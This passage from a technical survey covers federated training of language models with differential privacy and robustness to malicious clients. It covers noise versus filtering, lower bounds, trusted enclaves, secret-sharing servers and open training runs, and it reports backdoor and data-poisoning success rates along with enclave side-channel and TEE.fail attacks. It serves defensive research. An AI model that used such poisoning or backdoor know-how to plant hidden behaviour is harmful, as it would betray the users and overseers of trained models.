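If the clients trust the server, they can send their clipped updates without noise, and the server can add noise once after combining them. This requires much less noise than having each client add its own. Suppose 100 clients each need noise with a standard deviation of 1 to hide their updates. Averaging the noisy updates leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A trusted server needs only 0.01, because a change to one client's update changes the average by a hundredth as much. Clients can get similar accuracy by each adding a small share of the noise before secure aggregation, but fake clients can leave out their shares.

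The noise that clients add to their updates for privacy also hides malicious updates. Suppose the honest clients all have the same update, which contains 10,000 numbers and has a length of 1, and an attacker sends its exact opposite. The squared distance is 0 between two honest updates and 4 between an honest and a malicious one. If every client adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number, these squared distances become about 200 and 204, and each typically varies by about 3. A filter that compares distances can then no longer reliably tell malicious updates from honest ones. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that client noise made six existing defences treat malicious and honest updates almost alike. A trusted server avoids this problem by filtering the updates before it adds noise.

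The noise is far larger for a language model. For a LoRA update of 17.9 million numbers, a batch of 100 records, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, the formula gives a noise vector about 900 times as long as the longest gradient that clipping allows. Training can still make progress because the noise partly cancels out over many clients and steps, while the gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction.

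### The pessimistic result of 2021

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, concluded that combining client noise with robust filters was impractical for large models. They relied on a condition that researchers had used to prove that filters such as Krum work. It requires the random variation in the honest gradients to be small compared with the length of the true gradient. Client noise adds to this variation, so the condition becomes

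$$\frac{\sqrt{V+\dfrac{8\,d\,C^2\ln(1.25/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2b^2}}}{\lVert g\rVert}\;\le\;k(n,f)$$

where $V$ is the variance of an honest gradient without the noise, $g$ is the true gradient, $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number of malicious ones. The constant $k$ depends on the filter. The filter they studied most closely, minimum diameter averaging, averages the $n-f$ updates that lie closest together and has $k=(n-f)/(\sqrt8 f)$.

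The noise grows with $\sqrt d$, but the gradient cannot be longer than $C$. To satisfy the condition, clients must increase their batch size in proportion to $\sqrt d$, or the share of malicious clients must shrink accordingly. Guerraoui and colleagues say that ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000 images. This figure leaves out the constants. With them, a LoRA update of 17.9 million parameters would need at least 14,000 examples per client in every step, assuming 10% malicious clients, $\varepsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta=10^{-6}$. In Ye and colleagues' experiments on instruction tuning, each client had only 500 examples in total. For Krum and the median, the required batch size also grows with $\sqrt n$.

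Guerraoui and colleagues tested differential privacy together with resistance to malicious clients on a model with only 69 parameters that detects phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were malicious. With batches of 50, the privacy noise or the attack alone did little harm, but the two together made the model noticeably less accurate. With batches of 500, the model reached its normal accuracy despite both. The researchers therefore describe the conflict as a practical difficulty and not a strict impossibility.

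Later work relaxed their conclusion because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A filter that violates it may still work, as Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledged. The condition is also stricter than training requires. It can fail even without privacy noise, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as a model approaches its optimum. It also applies to each step separately, although noise can cancel out over many steps.

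Clients can reduce the noise by sending momentum, a running average of their gradients. If each new gradient gets a weight of 1% and the previous average keeps 99%, the standard deviation of the noise eventually falls by a factor of about 14. The server can then filter these steadier averages.

Guerraoui and colleagues also proved that, for some well-behaved problems, the training error grows in proportion to $d$ whatever filter the server uses. Later work did not remove this dependence on $d$, which comes from the privacy noise and would exist even without attackers.

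### A lower bound for a curious server

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out how much of the error comes from privacy, how much from malicious clients, and how much from having to deal with both. They assume an honest-but-curious server and allow any algorithm, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error $\varrho$ is at least

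$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2nm^2}\;+\;\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2m^2}\;+\;\frac{f}{n}\,G^2$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\varrho$ is the amount by which the finished model's average loss on the honest clients' data may exceed the lowest possible loss.
- $d$ is the number of parameters in the model.
- $n$ is the number of clients, of which up to $f$ are malicious, with $f<n/2$.
- $m$ is the number of records that each client holds.
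- $\varepsilon$ is the privacy parameter for one record, covering everything that its owner sends during the whole of training.
- $G$ is the heterogeneity of the honest clients' gradients.

The term with $d$ is the error from privacy alone, the term with $G^2$ is the error from robustness alone, and the middle term is the extra error from having both. The ratio of this joint term to the privacy term is $f/d$, so each malicious client adds as much error through the joint term as one extra parameter would add through the privacy term. With 10 malicious clients and 10 million parameters, the joint term is one millionth of the privacy term.

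More data per client reduces the two terms that contain $\varepsilon$ but not the heterogeneity term. Doubling $m$ cuts both $\varepsilon$ terms to a quarter of their size.

### How the proof works

The proof uses a simple task, estimating the average of the honest clients' data. The honest clients' average loss is the average squared distance between the estimate and their records, which is lowest when the estimate equals the average of those records. Allouah and colleagues derive each of the three terms separately.

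One way to find how much error privacy adds is to build a centralised algorithm from a private federated one. The centralised algorithm gives the same dataset of $m$ records to all $n$ clients and runs the federated algorithm. If the federated algorithm is accurate, the result is a good estimate of the dataset's average. But each record now affects the messages of all $n$ clients, so the privacy parameter rises from $\varepsilon$ to roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, which is a weaker guarantee. Earlier work showed that a centralised algorithm with privacy parameter $\varepsilon'$ must have an error of about $d/(\varepsilon'^2m^2)$. Substituting $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ for $\varepsilon'$ gives an error of about $d/(\varepsilon^2nm^2)$.

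The heterogeneity term comes from the same problem that limits all filters, which is that an unusual honest update can look like an attack.

For the joint term, Allouah and colleagues give a private dataset to one client, fill $f$ other clients' datasets with −1, and fill the remaining $n-f-1$ with +1. Because any $f$ clients could be malicious, the server's answer must be accurate for every possible group of $n-f$ honest clients. This implies that the answer also estimates the private dataset's average, with an error of at most about $(n-f)/(f+1)$ times $\varrho$. For 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the factor is about 8. A private estimate of a single number must have an error of about $1/(\varepsilon^2m^2)$, so in this example $\varrho$ must be at least about an eighth of that.

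The joint term has no factor of $d$ because this argument needs only one dimension. An algorithm whose error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor is evidence that the joint error can be small. The lower bound alone does not prove this, since a different argument might have given a larger bound.

In this algorithm, clients clip their gradients, add noise and send momentum to the server. For every possible group of $n-f$ clients, the server measures how much the group's updates vary along their direction of greatest variation. It then averages the updates from the group with the smallest such variation. Measuring variation in one direction at a time works well with privacy noise, which is large in total but spread evenly over all directions.

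This search is far too slow for practical use. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the server would have to examine about 17 trillion groups. For faster rules such as the coordinate-wise median, the known upper bound on the joint term is larger by a factor of $d$. Under that bound, the joint term in the example could be ten times the privacy term instead of a millionth of it. The median may do better than its bound, but the ratio of $f/d$ applies only to the slow method.

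### Assumptions and relevance to language models

The proof requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most $1/(4\sqrt{2n\ln(m+1)})$, which is about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 records each. Even the strictest of Google's Gboard models had an $\varepsilon$ of 0.994, although that guarantee protected whole clients. Allouah and colleagues say a different proof could remove this restriction but would give a somewhat weaker bound. Their matching algorithm also works with larger $\varepsilon$.

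The theorem also covers only algorithms that guarantee an error of at most $(f+1)/(100(n-f))$, which is about 0.0012 in the example. With 10 million parameters and $\varepsilon=0.007$, the privacy term is about 2,000. This is unrealistic as a prediction of the error, because the data in this part of the proof have length 1, so an algorithm that always outputs zero would have an error of at most 1. The result means that no algorithm can guarantee an error as small as 0.0012 in the worst case.

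There are further reasons why the bound does not predict results for language models:

- The matching upper bound assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards around it. The loss of a neural network does not have this shape.
- The algorithm sends momentum after every gradient step, whereas clients in federated averaging usually take many steps before they send anything.
- The lower bound describes the hardest possible data, where errors in all $d$ parameters matter. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already works, and many changes to its parameters may have little effect on its answers.
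- The error $\varrho$ measures average loss on honest clients' data. A backdoor that appears only with an unusual trigger could leave this loss almost unchanged.

The last limitation would remain even for a model that met all the mathematical assumptions. A small $\varrho$ means that the attackers have not made the model much worse in general, but the model could still have backdoors.

### Protecting whole clients with a trusted server

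Allouah and colleagues' guarantee protects individual records. In *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) study protection for everything a client contributes. They assume the server is trustworthy, but other clients can still inspect the model after each round, and outsiders can inspect the finished model.

Xiang and colleagues measure error by the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the end of training, which would be zero at the optimum. Apart from constants, they prove that in the worst case it is at least

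$$\frac{f}{n}G^2+\left(1+\frac fn\right)\frac{d\,G^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}$$

If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the privacy term is $1.1\times(100/90)^2\approx1.36$ times as large as it would be without attackers. Most of this increase comes from having only 90 honest clients, because each then makes up a larger part of the honest average.

The number of records per client, $m$, does not appear in the formula. In the worst case, each client holds $m$ copies of the same record, so collecting more records per client adds no information. Increasing the number of clients from 100 to a million, with the same share of attackers, makes the privacy term 100 million times smaller. Client-level privacy therefore suits large populations of phones much better than small groups of hospitals.

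The proof again has three parts. For privacy alone, Xiang and colleagues replace each client's dataset with its average, which turns the problem into ordinary private estimation with one record per client. The robustness part follows earlier work. For privacy and robustness together, they divide the clients into groups whose averages are positive, negative or zero, and construct cases that a private algorithm cannot tell apart even though the correct answers differ.

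They also designed an algorithm, ByzULDP, that nearly matches the bound for loss functions with a single lowest point. It uses the trimmed mean, which is much faster than searching through groups of clients. If the server drops the 10 highest and 10 lowest of 100 values, each remaining value counts for 1/80 of the average instead of 1/100, so the server needs about a quarter more noise than with plain averaging.

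The median needs far more noise than the mean. If 50 clients send −1 and 50 send 1, one further client can move the median from −1 to 1 by changing the value it sends. The same can happen with a million clients, so the noise must be large enough to hide the full jump however many clients take part.

ByzULDP also reduces the noise by mixing each client's message with the previous round's combined update. That update is already public, so only the new part can reveal anything. If the new part makes up 1% of the mix, the server needs only 1% as much noise in that round. Without this step, the error bound for neural networks and similar models grows without limit as training continues.

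Xiang and colleagues compare their method, ByzULDP, with an earlier one that protects whole clients without a trusted server. With 100 clients, 10 attackers and 10 million parameters, the attackers increase the noise-related part of the error bound by about 10% for ByzULDP and multiply it by about 11 for the earlier method. Both figures leave out constants, but they show how much a trusted server could help.

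The experiments used small image classifiers, not language models. Of the 1,000 clients, 250 were malicious, and each client had two kinds of image. Among the filters tested within ByzULDP, only the trimmed mean and centred clipping gave useful accuracy with privacy noise, and the trimmed mean did best.

### When privacy and robustness help each other

When the server is trusted, privacy and robustness can support each other. A robust estimate changes little when someone corrupts a few records, and privacy similarly requires that changing one record have little effect on the estimate. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for turning robust estimators into private ones.

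As an example of such a conversion, suppose nine people report the numbers 1 to 9 and the server must publish the median, 5, privately. For each possible answer, the server counts how many reports would have to change to make that answer the median. The count is 0 for 5, 1 for 6 and 4 for 9. The server then picks an answer at random, weighting each one by $e^{-\varepsilon q/2}$, where $q$ is its count. With $\varepsilon=1$, the weights are 1 for 5, 0.61 for 6 and 0.14 for 9. Changing one report changes each count by at most 1, so no answer becomes more than $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely. A few malicious reports also have a limited effect on the result.

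Hopkins and colleagues used their method to build efficient private estimators for the mean and covariance of high-dimensional Gaussian data. These estimators also tolerate a nearly optimal share of corrupted records. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) reports that the link also holds when estimating a property of the data themselves, such as their average. This is closer to the needs of a federated server, whose task is to average the updates it receives.

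A robust estimator is not automatically private, however. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Privacy must hold for every possible dataset, but robustness guarantees make sense only if the honest data follow some pattern. Privacy also requires the result to be insensitive to ordinary records, not only to outliers. The median, for example, resists extreme values, but when half the reports are −1 and half are 1, one ordinary report can reverse it.

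Differential privacy also provides some robustness to malicious clients. If a trusted server guarantees $\varepsilon$-differential privacy for each client, with $\delta=0$, then $f$ malicious clients can make any outcome at most $e^{f\varepsilon}$ times as likely. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and ten malicious clients, the factor is 2.7. If a backdoor had a 1% chance of appearing without their influence, they could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is about 22,000, so the guarantee is useless. An attacker who can create fake identities can also weaken the guarantee by increasing $f$.

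These results do not contradict Allouah and colleagues' bound. A trusted server can filter the original data and add noise only to the result. If the server cannot be trusted with the original data, each client must add noise before sending anything, so the server has to filter noisier data. Hopkins and colleagues' estimators also produce a single estimate, whereas federated training publishes a new model in every round and has to account for the combined privacy loss across rounds.

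### More noise can improve generalisation

The bounds for a curious server concern how well the model fits the honest clients' training data. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) instead study the generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training data. They found that as clients add more noise, the worst-case bound on this error first rises and then falls.

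Their analysis asks how much the model's loss on a new example could change if one honest client replaced one training record. A small change guarantees a small generalisation error. For losses without separate valleys, the change is at most about

$$2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{1}{(n-f)m}+\sqrt\kappa+\sqrt\kappa\,\frac sC\sqrt{1+\frac{d}{n-f}}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $T$ is the number of steps, $s$ is the standard deviation of the client noise, and $\kappa$ measures how far attackers can move the filter's result. Without attackers, $\kappa=0$ and the noise does not affect this bound. With attackers, more noise gives them more room to influence the filter.

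Differential privacy provides a second limit of $e^\varepsilon-1+\delta$ times the largest possible loss. At $\varepsilon=1$, this is about 1.7 times the largest loss, so it guarantees nothing. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, it is about a tenth of the largest loss, and more noise lowers it further.

Boudou and colleagues explain the turning point through membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Attackers who can tell can push the model in different directions depending on whether the record is present. Once the noise makes membership inference ineffective, they can no longer do this, and additional noise improves generalisation.

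More noise does not necessarily produce a better model, because loss on new data also depends on how well the model fits the training data, and noise makes that fit worse. The proof that the harmful effect is unavoidable assumes that the number of parameters stays within a fixed multiple of the number of honest clients. This assumption is far from realistic when ten clients train a LoRA update with millions of parameters.

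### Clipping and noise against backdoors

Researchers have also used clipping and noise against backdoors, often with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reported that clipping followed by a little Gaussian noise, which it called "weak" differential privacy, could weaken known attacks more than clipping alone.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* repeated the test on text in 2020. Light noise reduced the success rates of two backdoors in the Reddit model from 62% and 60% with clipping alone to 57% and 55%. On tweets, the rate fell from 43% to 35%. When clients added stronger noise, with a fairly strict privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon=1.7$, the two Reddit backdoors still succeeded 45% and 43% of the time. In another test, client noise with $\varepsilon=2.5$ reduced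 a backdoor's success rate to 10%, compared with 14% for light noise, but the model's normal accuracy fell to 67%.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found earlier that clipping weakened their attack more than noise did, because the backdoored model was far from the shared one. The backdoor still worked 25% of the time at a noise level of 0.1. Noise makes every update less precise but does not specifically remove the part that carries the backdoor. When several malicious clients push the model in the same direction, their contributions add up while the noise partly cancels.

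Li and colleagues' results for handwritten digits illustrate this. All clients, including the malicious ones, added noise with $\varepsilon=5$ for each record, and 30 clients took part in each round. Without any other defence, the results were:

| Malicious clients in each round | Backdoor success | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 40.9% | 89.4% |
| 4 of 30 | 82.3% | 90.7% |
| 6 of 30 | 96.6% | 89.1% |

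The noise gave some protection against two malicious clients but almost none against six. Stronger noise might have helped more, but Li and colleagues warn that very small values of $\varepsilon$ can make the model useless. For colour photographs, they had to use $\varepsilon=20$ to keep the model accurate enough. They also tested text, but with a simple tweet classifier, not a language model.

### Tests on federated language models

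None of the recent experiments on federated language models described here measures $\varepsilon$, accuracy and the success of a malicious client's backdoor together. Some measure privacy and accuracy, and others measure how well noise stops an attack on privacy.

*Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) tested private fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, with LoRA matrices of rank 8 and $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 2 and 3. Noise is a particular problem for LoRA because the model multiplies the two noisy matrices. The paper's method, LA-LoRA, was more accurate than three earlier methods on all four language tasks. Its advantage was smaller at $\varepsilon=3$, which requires less noise. The experiments did not include malicious clients.

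Two other studies from 2026 tested noise as a defense against privacy attacks on models trained with adapters, small trainable parts that clients add to a frozen model. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) found that noise of $\sigma=0.01$ left the models useful but stopped none of the text reconstructions, while $\sigma=1.5$ stopped all of them. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026), noise protected BERT, another small language model, against membership inference only when $\sigma$ was above 0.1. At that level, the model's accuracy fell below 56%.

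These results look worse for privacy than those with LA-LoRA, but privacy and accuracy depend on the clipping limit, batch size and number of steps as well as on $\sigma$. With larger batches, the same protection requires less noise relative to the average gradient. The attack studies show that some simple settings work badly, but this doesn't rule out better results from other private methods.

These studies do not establish how much noise would stop a malicious client's backdoor in a language model, or how much that noise would reduce accuracy. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one model at several values of $\varepsilon$, with and without malicious clients, and measuring its normal accuracy and the backdoor's success each time. They would also need to compare noise added by clients with noise added by a trusted server, since the theory predicts that the two reduce accuracy by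 very different amounts.

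## Trusted hardware and separate servers

If everyone trusted the server, it could read each update, filter out the bad ones and add a little noise to the result. Clients may be able to get most of these benefits without trusting the server's operator. The server can run the filter on hardware whose memory the operator cannot read, or the clients can split each update between several servers so that no single server can read it.

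### Filtering inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops other software on the machine, including the operating system, from reading it or changing the program inside. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which Google uses, protect a whole virtual machine this way.

Before clients send anything, they need to know which program the enclave is running. They find out through remote attestation, which *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) explains for a system at Meta. A training round with a filter could work as follows:

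1. The operator publishes the program's source code and the hash of the compiled program.
2. The processor computes the hash of the program it has loaded. It signs this hash, together with a public encryption key that the program has generated, using a signing key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. Each client checks the signature and compares the hash with the published one. If both are correct, it encrypts its update with the public key and uploads it.
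4. The program decrypts the updates inside the enclave and filters them.
5. It adds noise to the result and releases nothing else.

Suppose five clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20, as in the earlier comparison of filters. The operator sees only five encrypted messages. The program inside the enclave computes the trimmed mean, 0.97, adds random noise, say 0.05, and releases 1.02. Without the noise, someone who controlled four of the clients could learn about the fifth from the exact result.

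SEAR, an early research design, ran robust aggregation inside an enclave based on SGX, an older Intel technology. The program works on ordinary numbers, so clients do not need to produce the long proofs that a single untrusted server would require. Enclaves slow programs down. In preliminary measurements, Eichner and colleagues found that the slowdown was much greater for moving data in and out than for calculations, which could matter when many clients upload large updates.

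### Google's confidential federated computation

Google's earlier system for Gboard computed model updates on users' phones and used secure aggregation to hide them from the server. The server then added the noise for differential privacy, and nobody outside Google could check that it did. In 2024, Daly and colleagues gave further reasons for changing the design. Phones could not train models much larger than 10 to 20 million parameters, and secure aggregation did not stop a dishonest server from adding fake clients.

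In the new system, which Daly and colleagues described in 2026, each phone encrypts its training examples and uploads them once. Enclaves on Google's servers then compute the gradients, combine them and add the noise, so the system no longer needs secure aggregation. An attacker who breaks into these enclaves gets the training text itself, whereas one who defeated secure aggregation got updates and still had to reconstruct the text from them.

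A phone checks a key management service instead of every server that will handle its data. The service also runs in enclaves and holds the decryption keys. Each upload comes with an access policy that contains the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that may run it. The service releases keys only to enclaves that match the policy.

Phones upload data only if both the policy and the key service's software appear in a public transparency log, which is designed so that nobody can secretly change or delete an entry. Outsiders can therefore see every program that could process the data, even without a participating phone. Google also cannot secretly give one person's phone a weaker policy.

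The key service also prevents the operator from running the same program repeatedly and averaging the results to remove the noise. The service records how often each program has used the data and keeps this record in the same memory as the keys, so restarting the service to erase the record would also destroy the keys. Training can still recover from a crash. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206, it can resume from the state it saved in any round from 200 to 205. It cannot go back further, because it would then release the model from round 200 again with different noise.

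Fake clients help a dishonest operator much less here than with secure aggregation, because Google's program adds all the noise itself. It adds enough to hide any one phone's contribution even if the operator knows all the others.

Some things remain hard or impossible for outsiders to verify:

- They cannot be sure that Google's servers lose access to the data on time. The keys have expiry dates, but enclaves have no reliable clock, so an operator could keep the keys valid for longer by supplying the wrong time.
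- They cannot rely on the log to block a bad policy. Someone has to read the program and notice that it releases too much. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, but their production system did not do so.
- They may not be able to check all the software on the phone, because parts of some apps are proprietary.

### Results for Gboard

Daly and colleagues compared the two systems on Gboard language models. They measured privacy loss with zCDP, a variant of differential privacy in which smaller values mean stronger protection.

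| Measure | Earlier system | Enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Phones whose data trained a Japanese model | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Relative noise level for an English model at a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| zCDP of the English model in the live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for that model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The zCDP values in the live test correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 8.3 for the earlier system and 4.7 for the new one, using the standard conversion with $\delta=10^{-10}$. The test had 3.5 million phones in each group, and typing speed and the number of corrections were about the same for both models.

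The new system needs less noise because all the data is available before training starts. The program can use each phone's data equally often and spread its contributions as far apart as possible. In 5,000 rounds of training the English model, no phone took part more than three times, compared with up to eight times in the earlier system.

These models had at most 10 million parameters, fewer than the LoRA update that Zhang and colleagues trained for LLaMA. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected environment. Google has run a larger language model in enclaves, but without training it. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues used a four-billion-parameter Gemma model to sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic (*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, 2025). In December 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data* still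 described analytics as the system's main production use and model training as a promising next step.

### Malicious phones

Daly and colleagues do not describe any filter for malicious clients. In the new design, phones send training examples and the enclaves compute the updates, so an attacker can no longer send an arbitrary update. This prevents attacks that require one, such as model replacement. Differential privacy also limits how far one phone can move the model. But an attacker can still upload poisoned text, and the effects of many malicious phones can add up.

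Google could add a filter for malicious updates, since the enclaves can run any Python program. The filter's code would normally be public, so attackers could study it. Eichner and colleagues allow secret code only in steps that process one user's data at a time, because the privacy guarantee then holds whatever the secret code does. A classifier like the one in Safe-FedLLM, which scores each client separately, could therefore stay secret. Krum compares clients with one another, so its code would have to be public. The program would also have to add enough noise to account for how changing one client's update can change which update Krum selects.

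### What the operator can learn without opening the enclave

An operator may be able to infer private data from side channels, such as an enclave's message lengths, running time or memory use. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that Google's system did not prevent such leaks.

Researchers at Google later demonstrated two of them in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026), using a program that counts how many people use each app on each type of phone. The attacker sends fake reports that mention only five apps on Android, then adds the target's report. In an early version of the software, the enclave's encrypted message was 190 bytes if the target used Reddit on Android and 217 bytes if they used it on an iPhone, because the iPhone report added a new entry to the table. Anyone watching the network could see the difference.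 Someone with remote access to the server could get similar information from its memory use, which jumps when a growing table needs more space.

Bell-Clark and colleagues fixed the first leak by adding a random amount of padding to each message. For the second, they proposed randomising when the table grows. They left other side channels, such as message timing and the order in which a program reads its memory, for future research.

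Filters could leak information in the same way. If a program skipped further work on rejected updates, it would finish sooner when it rejected more of them. An operator could combine a target's update with fake ones and use the running time to learn whether the filter had rejected it. To prevent this, the program would have to do the same amount of work for accepted and rejected updates.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

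In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they built a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory. The traffic is encrypted, but on AMD's processors the same value at the same memory address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value changes or repeats. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

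The most serious result was the theft of attestation keys from Intel machines that still passed as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can run any program on an unprotected machine and sign a statement that it is the approved program running in a genuine enclave. Clients would accept the signature and encrypt their data with a key the attacker holds. The researchers also used stolen keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation check while running graphics processor workloads without protection, so moving larger models to protected graphics processors would not avoid the problem.

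The attack requires physical access because someone has to install the device between the processor and the memory (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*). AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix, since SEV-SNP was never meant to withstand physical attacks. Eichner and colleagues had also excluded physical attacks from their security analysis, partly because they considered them extremely sophisticated. That reason is weaker now that hobbyists can carry out such an attack with second-hand equipment.

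In a guarded data centre, enclaves still protect against remote intruders and employees who cannot reach the machines. But the company that runs the data centre can give someone physical access, and clients may want protection from that company. Eichner and colleagues argue that the data stays private if either the hardware works as promised or the operator is honest. TEE.fail undermines the hardware's protection against anyone with physical access, so clients must rely more on the operator's honesty. If the operator rents its servers from a separate cloud company, the attack would also need help from someone at that company.

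### Enclaves on a contributor's own machine

In an open network, contributors own their machines, so they can attach whatever they like to them and spend months on an attack without having to get past guards.

A network might use enclaves on contributors' machines to verify that they trained honestly. Intel's OpenFL takes this approach. Its server checks which code ran in a contributor's enclave before accepting the update, as Daly and colleagues explain. This rules out crafted updates as long as the enclave is secure. A contributor with a stolen attestation key could send any update with a valid signature. The contributor could also use the key to pose as many participants, unless the network detected that all their signatures came from the same chip.

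Even a perfect enclave would not stop a contributor from training on poisoned text, because attestation shows which program ran but not whether its data was trustworthy. The risk to privacy is greater if contributors' machines also process other people's data, since a successful attacker could read it.

An open network could instead accept data from anyone and process it in a guarded data centre. This would avoid relying on contributors' hardware, but contributors would have to trust the data centre's operator.

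### Splitting updates between servers

Clients can avoid relying on special hardware by dividing their updates between servers run by different organisations. *PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) describes the basic method, in which a client splits each number in its update into random shares that add up to it and sends one share to each server.

Suppose there are two servers, and the clients calculate modulo 100:

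| Client | Update | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 67 | 37 |
| 2 | 7 | 52 | 55 |
| 3 (attacker) | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| Total | 71 | 9 | 62 |

Each server adds up its own column, and the two results sum to the correct total, 71. Neither server learns anything about an individual update, because each share on its own is a random number. But this alone does not stop the attacker from sending 60.

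Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, lets the servers check hidden values jointly. For example, to compute the squared length of a client's update, the servers must square each hidden number and add the results. They can add shares without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply hidden numbers, and an update contains millions of numbers. Prio has the client do the multiplications and prove that it did them correctly.

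The client finds a line that passes through its numbers, $f(t)=2+t$, which equals 3 at $t=1$ and 4 at $t=2$. It squares this to get

$$h(t)=f(t)^2=4+4t+t^2$$

and sends the servers shares of the three coefficients. The values of $h$ at 1 and 2 are 9 and 16, which add up to the squared length, 25. The servers then pick a random point, such as $t=5$, and check that $h(5)=f(5)^2$. Here both sides are 49. A false $h$ could agree with $f^2$ at no more than two points, so a random point from a large range would almost certainly reveal the lie.

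For longer updates, the client uses a curve of higher degree, but the servers still need only one joint multiplication for this check. The real protocol adds randomness so that the check reveals nothing about the update, and the client proves in a similar way that the length is within the limit. The checks use only ordinary modular arithmetic, so they should be much faster than the single-server proofs, which could take hours for a LoRA update.

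### PRECAD and PetalGuard

PRECAD combines a size check on shares with differential privacy. It is designed for groups such as hospitals that want to protect individual records. Each client clips the gradient of every record and then clips its whole update. Two servers jointly verify that the update is within the limit, sum the accepted updates, and add noise to the total. They learn only the noisy total and whether each update passed. The noise does not interfere with the check because the servers add it afterwards.

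This arrangement needs almost as little noise as a single trusted server. If a trusted server would need to add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the total, PRECAD's two servers together add about 1.4. Each server adds noise of 1 because a curious server could subtract its own noise. If clients trust both servers not to be curious, total noise of 1 is enough.

Like other size limits, PRECAD's check can miss a backdoor built up through many small updates. Gu and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol. A malicious server could change its total or fail to add its noise.

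PetalGuard's *Private Federated Learning Framework for Large Language Models* applies the multi-server approach to language models. The software builds on Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, and supports graphics processors, clients that drop out, and models larger than the 2-gigabyte limit of a common communication system. Its homepage lists protection against model poisoning as a planned feature but doesn't explain how it would work. The page also gives no model sizes or test results, so it is not evidence that separate servers can filter updates to a large language model.

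### Why clients cannot check for collusion

Two servers that combine their shares can read every update. They can do this secretly after the round, without changing anything the clients receive. An auditor could inspect the published code and confirm that the totals are correct without discovering that someone had copied one server's shares to the other.

Clients therefore have to judge whether the operators are likely to collude. Rival companies or institutions in different countries may have good reasons not to, and contracts can penalize collusion. But both operators might rent machines from the same cloud company, or an intruder might break into both operators' servers. In an open network, the two operators could be the same person under different names.

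Adding servers improves privacy because an attacker needs the shares from all of them. With ten servers, one honest operator is enough to keep the updates private. But the servers need every share to compute the total, so a single server that goes offline can stop the round. Secret sharing with a threshold of seven would let the round finish with three servers offline, but seven colluding servers could then read the updates.

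Eichner and colleagues suggest combining enclaves with calculations on secret shares. Each server could hold its shares in an enclave, ideally on a chip from a different manufacturer. Two dishonest operators would then have to break into both enclaves to combine the shares. The TEE.fail attack worked against both Intel and AMD, so this design would not stop operators who can tamper with their own machines.

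## Open training runs on public data

The leading open training runs of 2026 use public text, so anyone can read and test the clients' updates without exposing private data. The published results provide much more evidence about the quality of the models than about how well the runs would withstand a deliberate attack.

### Covenant-72B

In March 2026, the company Covenant AI presented a language model with 72 billion parameters that clients had trained together over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest run of its kind so far. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-centre graphics processors, could join without approval. The clients trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all web text from the public DCLM collection.

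In each round, a client trained for 20 minutes, which covered 30 steps and about 12 million tokens. Its full update would have been 288 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so the clients compressed their updates with a method called SparseLoCo:

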